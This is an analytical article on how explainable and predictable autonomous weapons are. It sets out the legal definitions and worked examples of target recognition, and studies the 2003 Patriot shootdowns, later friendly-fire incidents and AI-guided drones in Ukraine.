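# Explainability and predictability of autonomous weapons, on Earth and in orbit

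## What it means to explain or predict an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly for narrow jobs such as shooting down incoming missiles. The older ones are rule-based, meaning they follow rules that engineers wrote. A growing share are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated practice, and even their builders often cannot say why they produce a given output. Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced a given output. Predictability is the degree to which people can say in advance what a system will do, and with what effects, in the setting where they use it. Both concepts also apply to weapons in orbit, where speed and distance leave people less time to intervene.

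### The definitions, and the old weapons that fit them

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, if they can attack without further input. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considers a weapon autonomous if it can perform the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets on its own, whatever else people control. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats the two definitions as versions of one "standard view", which many campaigners and scholars share.

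States have worked on a third wording in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 4 September 2026, their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) agreed by consensus on a characterization. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life as the result, without intervention by its operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record that coverage depends only on a system's capability, not on its designers' purpose. The chair also distinguished between attackers picking out a particular formation themselves and naming a class of objects from which the system chooses. A system is still covered if the attackers name only the class.

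"Capability" is a broad term. The draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated" combination, while the adopted text requires only that the parts operate together. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari pointed out a possible consequence for a network of sensors, processors and launchers. One sensor may find a target today and another tomorrow, so people may not be able to determine in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. This also makes it difficult to explain or predict "the weapon", because the combination may form only during the attack.

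Plenty of old equipment fits this description. Lundgren and Wood list anti-radiation missiles, missile interception systems and even landmines. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar pulses. Its computer compares their frequency and rhythm with stored patterns, and the missile steers towards the source of pulses that match. In some modes, a crew can launch it before the enemy has switched the radar on. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on ships since 1980, has its own radar. Its computer checks each approaching object against set limits of speed and heading, aims, fires, tracks the outgoing rounds and corrects the aim. In automatic mode, the crew does nothing after switching the gun on.

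Some definitions are much stricter. Until recently, British doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the government to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard require a system that can change its own internal states and perhaps its own rules. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition settles the argument in advance, because nobody could adequately test a weapon that rewrites itself, so every autonomous weapon would be unpredictable and therefore unlawful. They also find the standard view too broad (a chatbot that picks out foreign users and posts messages to them might count), but they keep it as a base and add detail. Their objection seems right for present purposes, because predictability has to be investigated for each weapon and should not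 follow from the definition of autonomy.

### One image through two systems

None of the three wordings contains the word "AI", so both a purely mechanical weapon and one built around a neural network can qualify. To see the difference between them, suppose a drone flies over a field and its infrared camera takes one picture, which is a grid of 640 by 512 numbers, each representing the warmth of a small patch of ground. A tank stands at the edge of the field with its engine running.

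A rule-based system might start by discarding every pixel in the picture below a set temperature and grouping the neighbouring pixels that remain into shapes. From the drone's height and the angle of the lens, the program calculates that one shape is seven metres long and three and a half wide. An engineer has specified that the target tanks are six to eight metres long, three to four wide, and hottest at the rear. The shape meets all three conditions and lies inside the area the commander drew on the map, so the program orders an attack. If the shape later turns out to have been a lorry with a hot load, an investigator can retrace the steps and find the rule that was too loose.

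A learned system starts from the same grid, but most of the work happened months earlier. Engineers gathered thousands of labelled pictures and ran each one through a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. After each picture the training program compared the output with the label and nudged every multiplier, or weight, in the direction that would have made the error smaller. When the errors were few enough, the engineers froze the weights. In flight, the network multiplies small patches of the new picture by its weights, adds up the results, sets negative sums to zero and repeats this through dozens of layers. At the end there is one score for each class of object, say 5 for a tank, 2 for a lorry and 1 for a tractor. A standard formula turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

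share of class *i* = e^(score *i*) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

Here the shares come to 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If the engineers have set the bar for an attack at 0.9, the system attacks.

The figure of 0.936 is only the tank's share among the three available classes, not a 94 per cent chance that the object is a tank. If the object were a horsebox, the formula would still divide a total of one among tank, lorry and tractor, possibly just as unevenly.

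A system is opaque when people know its inputs and outputs but cannot follow why one leads to the other. In this example, only the weights are opaque. The camera, the 0.9 threshold and the boundary on the map are as readable as anything in the rule-based system. The weights are opaque even if nobody hides them, because an engineer can print out all of them, perhaps many millions, and find none that stands for "gun barrel" or "tracks". The network may be responding to the outline of the tank or to churned mud that happened to surround the tanks in the training pictures, and either could produce the score of 0.936 here.

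Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons law, discussed much the same case with two colleagues in the podcast *Predictability & understanding technology* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021). They argued that the user of such a recogniser can say only that it will attack things that resemble tanks in some abstract way that nobody can spell out. Their test was whether the user can describe, before the attack, the outside conditions that will trigger force, which does not require reading code. A rule-based system can also fail this test if its rules run to hundreds of thousands of lines and its crew has had a week's training. How explainable a system is depends partly on who needs the explanation, because a commander about to launch needs a different account from an engineer investigating a mistake. A research field called explainable AI tries to recover reasons from trained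 networks. Nathan Wood noted in 2024 that both the ICRC and the Pentagon name explainability as a key factor in military AI.

Real weapons often combine the two kinds of software, with hand-written limits on a learned recogniser. This is one reason Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one military system will not always apply to another.

### Knowing why and knowing what

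In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) set out the demands that AI should do what people expect and do so for intelligible reasons. The study calls the second demand "understandability", which is close to explainability as defined above. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's press release on the study, described "significant ambiguity" about both ideas. The vocabulary has not settled since. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, uses "transparency" as an umbrella term for explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability.

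Predictability covers several things a commander might want to know about an autonomous weapon: its technical performance, meaning whether it will do as well as it did in tests; its behaviour in a given setting, such as over a particular valley on a particular afternoon; and its effects, such as who will die and how the enemy will respond.

It is possible to know a system's performance well and still know little about the other two. Suppose the tank recogniser detects 97 per cent of tanks and mistakes 3 per cent of other vehicles for tanks, and that these figures are exactly right. If a valley holds 1,000 vehicles and ten of them are tanks, the system will flag about ten tanks and about thirty other vehicles, so about three in four alarms will be false. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are tanks, only about one alarm in thirty-three from the same recogniser will be false. Even the number of false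 alarms does not determine the effects, because a false alarm may be an abandoned lorry or a full bus.

The 97 per cent figure is also less reliable the less the test pictures resemble the valley. Engineers call it distribution shift when a system operates in conditions that differ from those in which they trained and tested it. Snow, smoke or a new kind of camouflage can cause such a shift.

Predictability also differs from reliability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) ties predictability to the question "what will the system do?" and notes that a failure can be predictable. For example, a seeker that always loses its target in fog is unreliable in those conditions, but a crew that knows this can plan around it.

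Explainability and predictability can occur in any combination:

- **Explainable and predictable.** A ship's close-in gun, far out at sea with no friendly aircraft about. The crew knows the rules, and little except an attacking missile will satisfy them.
- **Explainable but unpredictable.** An anti-vehicle mine. A spring gives way when something heavier than, say, 150 kilograms presses on it, and there is nothing more to explain. Nobody can say whose vehicle it will be, or in which year.
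- **Opaque but predictable.** A learned recogniser that looks for one class of warship on open water, after thousands of trials in the same waters and weather. Its makers cannot name the cues, but they know how often it is right.
- **Opaque and unpredictable.** The same recogniser in a crowded harbour on another continent, with its weights still adjusting as it goes.

Moyes would disagree with the third of these. Minor and colleagues argue that a user who doesn't understand a weapon cannot predict what it will do, and so has no meaningful control over it. Yet people can predict things they cannot explain by keeping records. Handlers trust a mine-detecting dog because of its results, without knowing what it smells. But a record covers only the conditions in which it was compiled. If the engineers had known that their network was relying on churned mud, they could have predicted, without testing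 it on dry ground, that it would fail there. An explanation is therefore most valuable when conditions change, as they usually do in war.

*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a speaker's text from a Red Cross conference, is more sceptical of the whole concern. It questions what "predictability" requires and argues that focusing on it is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. A weapon can be predictably awful, but the same text also claims that engineers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours, and anyone who relies on that is predicting how the weapons will behave.

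### Two kinds of verification

Technical verification means checking that a system meets its specification, by test or by proof. With the rule-based tank finder, an engineer could hope to prove that the program never orders an attack on a shape outside the boundary on the map. Nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a tank is, so engineers have to test the learned recogniser on sample pictures instead. If it gets *n* test pictures right with no errors, its true error rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below roughly 3/*n* (from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for the error rate *p*). Three thousand clean results therefore support a rate below one in a thousand, provided that the pictures are a fair sample of what the weapon will meet.

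If the software keeps learning after it is tested, the results describe an earlier version of the system. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) cites an official American study that found conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) goes further and argues that evaluations cannot solve the problem, since "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". That is a fair warning about failures nobody thought to look for, but it does not make testing useless. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) considers the outputs of large language models inherently unpredictable, yet accepts that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem.

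Treaty verification is the separate activity of checking that another state keeps an agreement. Inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph silos, but autonomy is mostly software, so a drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that does not. A state could show inspectors one version of the software and load another the next day. Inspecting the software would also require access to code and data that states guard closely. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session in Geneva, Turkey stated for the record that the agreed text should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

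### Human involvement and the laws of war

People may approve each of an autonomous weapon's attacks ("in the loop"), supervise the weapon and be able to stop it ("on the loop"), or play no part after activation ("out of the loop"). In the tank example, an operator in the loop sees the 0.936 and must press a key before the drone attacks. An operator on the loop sees it and has a few seconds to press a key to stop the attack. With nobody involved, the drone attacks. Under the American definition, a weapon is autonomous if an operator merely supervises it, but not if it waits for approval of each target.

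These labels describe who has the last word, but a human who has it may have less control than the labels suggest. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view ten kilometres away arrives in 33 seconds, which leaves a supervisor time to do little except trust the gun. Even with more time, people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). Opacity makes this worse because the operator sees only a number, without any reasons that could be checked. An analyst advised by an opaque recogniser still has some chance of catching its errors. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that giving the same recogniser authority to attack could lead to mistaken engagements that nobody foresaw and perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

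The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, place duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks. The rule of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

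All of these duties depend on prediction. Commanders must be able to predict what a weapon will engage in a particular place to meet the duty of distinction, and they need an estimate of its effects to judge proportionality. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty here, bans attacks by means whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires, and its Article 36 obliges states to review whether new weapons are lawful. Lundgren and Wood conclude that a weapon able to rewrite its own program would violate both provisions. The draft elements from Geneva would similarly ban the use of autonomous weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack.

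These rules are a less direct basis for requiring explanation. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) interprets the Geneva draft as requiring explainability and traceability as well as predictability and reliability, and links all four to the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks. The clearer argument for explanation concerns responsibility after a weapon has been used. An army can always name someone to blame, but, as Moyes argued, there is something wrong with holding users accountable for results they had no means of understanding.

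### Orbits and speeds

A satellite in low Earth orbit, which extends to about 2,000 kilometres up, has to move fast to stay there. At 400 kilometres it travels at about 7.7 kilometres a second and circles the planet in some 92 minutes. A satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres above the equator, moves at about 3.1 kilometres a second and circles the Earth once each time the Earth turns, so it stays above the same spot. Two objects in low orbits that cross almost head-on can approach each other at around 15 kilometres a second, which closes a gap of 150 kilometres in ten seconds. But satellites that share nearly the same orbit may drift towards each other at walking pace, and a controller on the ground can have hours to decide.

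## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. It uses rules to classify the objects on its radar. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, which in 2003 was a van with two people inside. The computer's results appear there as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the system to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

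The Army psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use the mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to work through every step.

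In 2003 the Patriot batteries' job was again to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. At 2.48 am Kuwaiti time, the Tornado was at about 18,000 feet, returning from Iraq, and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on its screen, indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at the battery.

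The computer recognised such missiles by their flight profile and a few other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

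The IFF check failed too. The battery sent the encrypted signal, called Mode 4, but the Tornado did not respond. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure in the transponder, which the cockpit might not have displayed. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture.

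According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work, gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different intervals. The board also said that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew fired, as its rules of engagement allowed.

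*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, had concluded that the crew acted in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, and had attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British board also counted the transponder among its eight contributory factors, but five of the others concerned the Patriot: its classification criteria, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and training, its IFF procedures, and the battery's "autonomous" operation, by which the board meant that the battery was largely cut off from its headquarters. The British list seems the better explanation, because a broken transponder only leaves an aircraft unidentified, and it was the Patriot's criteria that classified this one as a missile.

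### The F/A-18

In his last e-mail home, the Navy pilot Nathan White named American Patriot missiles among his top concerns, according to UPI (2003). By then commanders had added a safeguard. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone had checked again and returned the launchers to ready.

According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, electromagnetic interference with the radar caused the system to report a nonexistent ballistic missile on 2 April. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. In that mode, readying the launchers allowed the system to fire, and the first available launcher did. This type of interceptor switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. Since there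 was no ballistic missile to find, the seeker picked up White's aircraft.

Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings, according to a *Washington Post* article archived by the AI Incident Database. The published summary attributed the loss to two batteries that mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and to soldiers who violated launch procedures. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* noted that the summary gave no reason for the mistake. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

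Hawley is one insider writing 14 years later, but his account supplies the missing mechanism. It also fits what the television reporter Robert Riggs saw while embedded with a Patriot battery. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L* (2004), Riggs described crews watching "spurious targets" that the system identified as ballistic missiles. Some were American aircraft, and others did not correspond to any real object.

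### Explained afterwards

Both shootdowns are easy to explain in engineering terms, and anyone with the specifications could retrace the steps that led to them. The Tornado met the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The F/A-18 was shot down because the system, when in automatic mode, fires if a launcher is ready and there is a hostile track.

Yet nobody had predicted that an aircraft flying the published approach to Ali Al Salem with a dead transponder would meet that battery's criteria for a missile. Programmers had the criteria, airspace planners had the route, and the Army knew where its batteries were, but no one had put these facts together. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the Tornado might have taken a different route if the planners had considered the Patriots' positions. Readable rules make such a prediction possible, but someone still has to check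 the rules against the actual airspace.

In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war. Operational tests had also exposed errors in classifying tracks, as Hawley reported in 2007, but the information never reached crew training. Hawley thinks specialists in his field can predict very well what kinds of error a system will produce, but are very bad at predicting how many there will be and when. A commander deciding whether to switch on automatic mode on a given night needs some idea of their number and timing, though knowing the kinds of error should have been enough to make the Army more careful.

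### Many friends and few enemies

The tank recogniser's false-alarm problem also affects far more accurate systems if real targets are rare enough. Suppose a battery's radar tracks 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile missiles, and its computer classifies 99.9 per cent of each correctly. On average, it will misclassify 10 friendly aircraft as hostile, about as many as the missiles it correctly identifies.

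share of alarms that are false = 10 ÷ (10 + 9.99) ≈ 50 per cent

A crew that hears "99.9 per cent accurate" may reasonably assume that an alarm is almost certainly real, when the chance is only about 50 per cent. For only one alarm in ten to be false, the computer could misclassify only about one friendly aircraft in 9,000, assuming it still recognised missiles at the same rate.

The real ratio in Iraq was worse. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged, which it rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With the same 99.9 per cent accuracy, 41 friendly flights and about nine missiles would set off alarms, so more than four in five would be false.

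American Patriots did far better than that, counting only what they fired at. They made two wrongful engagements in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, but those two were 18 per cent of the 11 engagements. The count understates the software's errors because it leaves out every false alarm on which a crew held fire. The rate per flight is also rough, since some flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several.

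The Patriot's error with the Tornado was systematic, whereas the arithmetic assumes random errors. Any similar aircraft with a non-working transponder on the same descent would probably have met the same criteria, so average accuracy is a poor guide to the risk to such an aircraft.

Tighter criteria would reduce false alarms but raise the risk of missing real weapons, and misses also kill people. In the first days of the Iran war in 2026, an Iranian drone evaded American defences in Kuwait and killed six soldiers, according to an Army inquiry described in MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026).

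A second, independent check helps much more. An operator who had other information and judged 99 per cent of the alarms correctly would accept, on average, only 0.1 of the 10 false alarms and nearly all the real ones. But an operator who only repeats what is on the screen would accept all 10 false alarms.

### Why supervising a machine is hard

Automation bias makes operators repeat what the screen shows, and according to Hawley it also makes them monitor the system poorly. In 2003 the Army encouraged this bias by training Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Army investigators criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" at the expense of judgement.

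Better attitudes would solve only part of the problem. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study of the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for hours, and someone who has not been following the air picture needs time to rebuild it, and the last minute does not leave enough. A long run of correct classifications also gives the crew less reason to check the next one. Crews lose the skill of intervening when they don't use it, and the unusual situations that require it are hard to reproduce in simulators.

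Patriot's design made this harder because, Hawley explains, operators in automatic mode had few chances to influence an engagement beyond letting it run or stopping it. Adding automation therefore increased the expertise a crew needed, contrary to the common belief that it lets an army manage with less. Hawley concludes that an automated system operated by a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

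Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm people who insist on approving each shot. The Defense Science Board agreed that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but objected that the Army had used one in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that getting approval was often too slow to be practical against ballistic missiles. Patriots did not fire again in that campaign, and similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

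The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, repairs to Mode 4 and better data sharing between air defence systems. By December 2004 the U.S. Army had added satellite radio links at battalion headquarters and software to improve how Patriot identifies and classifies objects, according to its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The head of RAF Strike Command called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

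A larger software package followed, and a new fire coordination centre brought more people and information to each decision. The Army tested both in 2006. Hawley found that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", partly because the soldiers had not mastered the new equipment. Instructors began to teach crews to question the computer's classifications and to practise cases modelled on the shootdowns. But a decade later, Hawley wrote in *Patriot Wars*, training was not substantially longer, and the same errors still occurred in tests whenever events departed from the script.

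### Friendly fire since 2024

In December 2024 the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The downed jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The cruiser fired on its captain's decision, unlike the launcher in the second Patriot case.

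The Navy published its findings a year later and mainly blamed people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" for the captain and poor cohesion across the group. The investigators judged the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

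Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the ship's IFF and its data link with other forces had also been faulty for weeks, and that the crew's "expectation and false belief" that they worked contributed to the shootdown. Navy officers told TWZ that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on military AI, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems. The *Gettysburg* findings support this only in part. Nobody on watch could have rewritten the software, but the investigators thought the captain had enough other information to hold fire.

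The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 is harder to attribute. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which led to speculation about Patriots. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* asked whether a crew, its software or both had failed to recognise the jets' IFF signals. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who suspected that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down. Neither government had confirmed which weapon was used when Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* appeared, so the case is weak evidence about automated defences.

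On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed in the Middle East after another American aircraft fired on it, as Toropin (2026) reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. The pilot ejected safely. The military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's new term for friendly fire, and was still investigating how it happened.

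## Drones with machine vision in Ukraine

Patriot classified objects by rules that engineers had written. Many attack drones in Ukraine instead carry small trained neural networks that recognise a vehicle in a camera image and help steer the drone into it. Russia and Ukraine adopted these networks mainly because jamming kept cutting the radio link between drones and their pilots.

### The lost link

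The most common attack drones in the war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters whose pilots steer by live video until the drone hits its target and explodes. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with radio noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study from early 2025, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 or 300 metres, and larger ones that cover wide areas. Ukraine's jammers also often interfere with its own drones, and hills and buildings can block the signal. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, during which a lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 to 33 metres.

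Many drones therefore fail in the last few hundred metres, after the pilot has found a target. A drone that can store what the target looks like and steer itself doesn't need the link for that stretch. The lost-link argument for autonomy is strongest in this case, because a person has already chosen the target and, without autonomy, the armed drone would come down wherever it lost its signal.

An alternative to machine guidance is to control the drone through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Russian forces attacked with these drones from mid-2024. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), both sides turned to them while machine vision was still immature. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

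### Locking, tracking and striking

CSIS describes an attack with VGI-9, one of Ukraine's most widely used guidance systems. The pilot enters a code to unlock the targeting function and flies the drone towards the target area while monitoring signal quality. If jamming breaks the link, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. The software then flies the drone, although the pilot can still adjust the aim slightly, for example towards thinner armour, if the link is working.

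A rival module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm finds the target again in each new frame of video, a second flies the drone towards it, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. In a simple tracker, the software takes the patch of the image inside the square, searches the next frame for the patch that most resembles it, and repeats this many times a second. If the best match is left of centre, the drone turns left. As the drone closes in, the target looks larger and the viewing angle changes, so the software must keep updating its record of how the target looks, and a small error in one update can carry over into the next.

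| Step | Drone with terminal guidance | Drone that chooses its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the area | Person | Person |
| Finding a possible target | Person, sometimes with software marking candidates | Software |
| Deciding to attack it | Person | Software |
| Tracking it | Software | Software |
| Steering to impact | Software | Software |
| Correcting the aim | Person, while the link lasts | Usually nobody |

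Under the American definition, a drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon, because its pilot selects the target. But the drone may hit something else. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. An accumulated tracking error could produce that result, though the footage alone is not enough to determine the cause.

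Some guidance software also adjusts the pilot's aim point. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, that his system had a "memory bank" of motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he sets an aim point during the approach, two or three kilometres from a car, the software adjusts it to the car. This helps when there is one car, but if a second vehicle stands beside it, the software may determine which of them the drone hits.

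The pilot also has to predict what will happen after the lock. Litnarovych (2026) reported that Ukrainian drones use machine vision for the last several hundred metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The maker of ZIR, another Ukrainian module, says it can operate on its own for up to three kilometres, which would take 108 seconds at the same speed. If the link is lost and a bus pulls up next to the target in that time, nobody can call off the attack.

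### Evidence of drones that choose targets

In the terms used by the chair of the Geneva talks, a pilot who locks onto one lorry has picked out the target, while a crew that sends a drone to search a district for lorries has specified only a class of target.

Terminal guidance is common and well documented. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Pavlov and Hunder reported that Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems by November 2025, some of them in thousands of drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on larger fixed-wing drones to 2026. The larger drones have been hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front since the spring.

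CSIS found in early 2025 that pilots still flew the final approach of the Lyutyi, a long-range drone that attacks Russian oil refineries, mostly by hand. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported in June that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, some long-range drones navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite pictures, then switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach.

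The evidence for drones that choose their own targets is much thinner:

- **Chasiv Yar, mid-2024.** Ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The government has not confirmed it.
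- **Russian swarm drones, May 2025.** A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert cited by the Institute for the Study of War described Russian drones that flew in groups of two to six and could select targets without an operator's approval. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day.
- **A Ukrainian "mothership", May 2025.** Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital transformation minister, announced a carrier drone that could find and strike targets with two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres away.
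- **Wreckage of a Russian drone, August 2026.** Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that Ukrainian investigators had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, with readable object-recognition code.

Nearly all of this information comes from a developer selling a product or from one side describing the other's weapons. Fedorov's announcement also seems inconsistent with Ukraine's official position that it fields no such systems and that a human must decide on every strike. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who described existing capabilities as "task-level autonomy", meaning tracking, navigation and terminal guidance.

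Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but this does not establish that the drones over Kyiv did so. In October, Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year.

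The technical step from one kind of drone to the other is small. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons, argues that existing hardware and software can already do everything without an operator. Both sides therefore very probably have the capability, but outside observers can't easily tell how often anyone uses it, because both kinds of drone can make the same final approach. A drone that has cut its link may also leave no video or operator's log, as Small Wars Journal points out.

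The code in the August wreckage is a partial exception. From readable code, investigators can learn which classes of object the drone was set to detect and perhaps how high a score it needed, but not why the network gave an object that score. They can learn even this much only if the manufacturer was careless enough to leave the code unencrypted. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it, according to CSIS, and the same encryption would obstruct an outside investigator.

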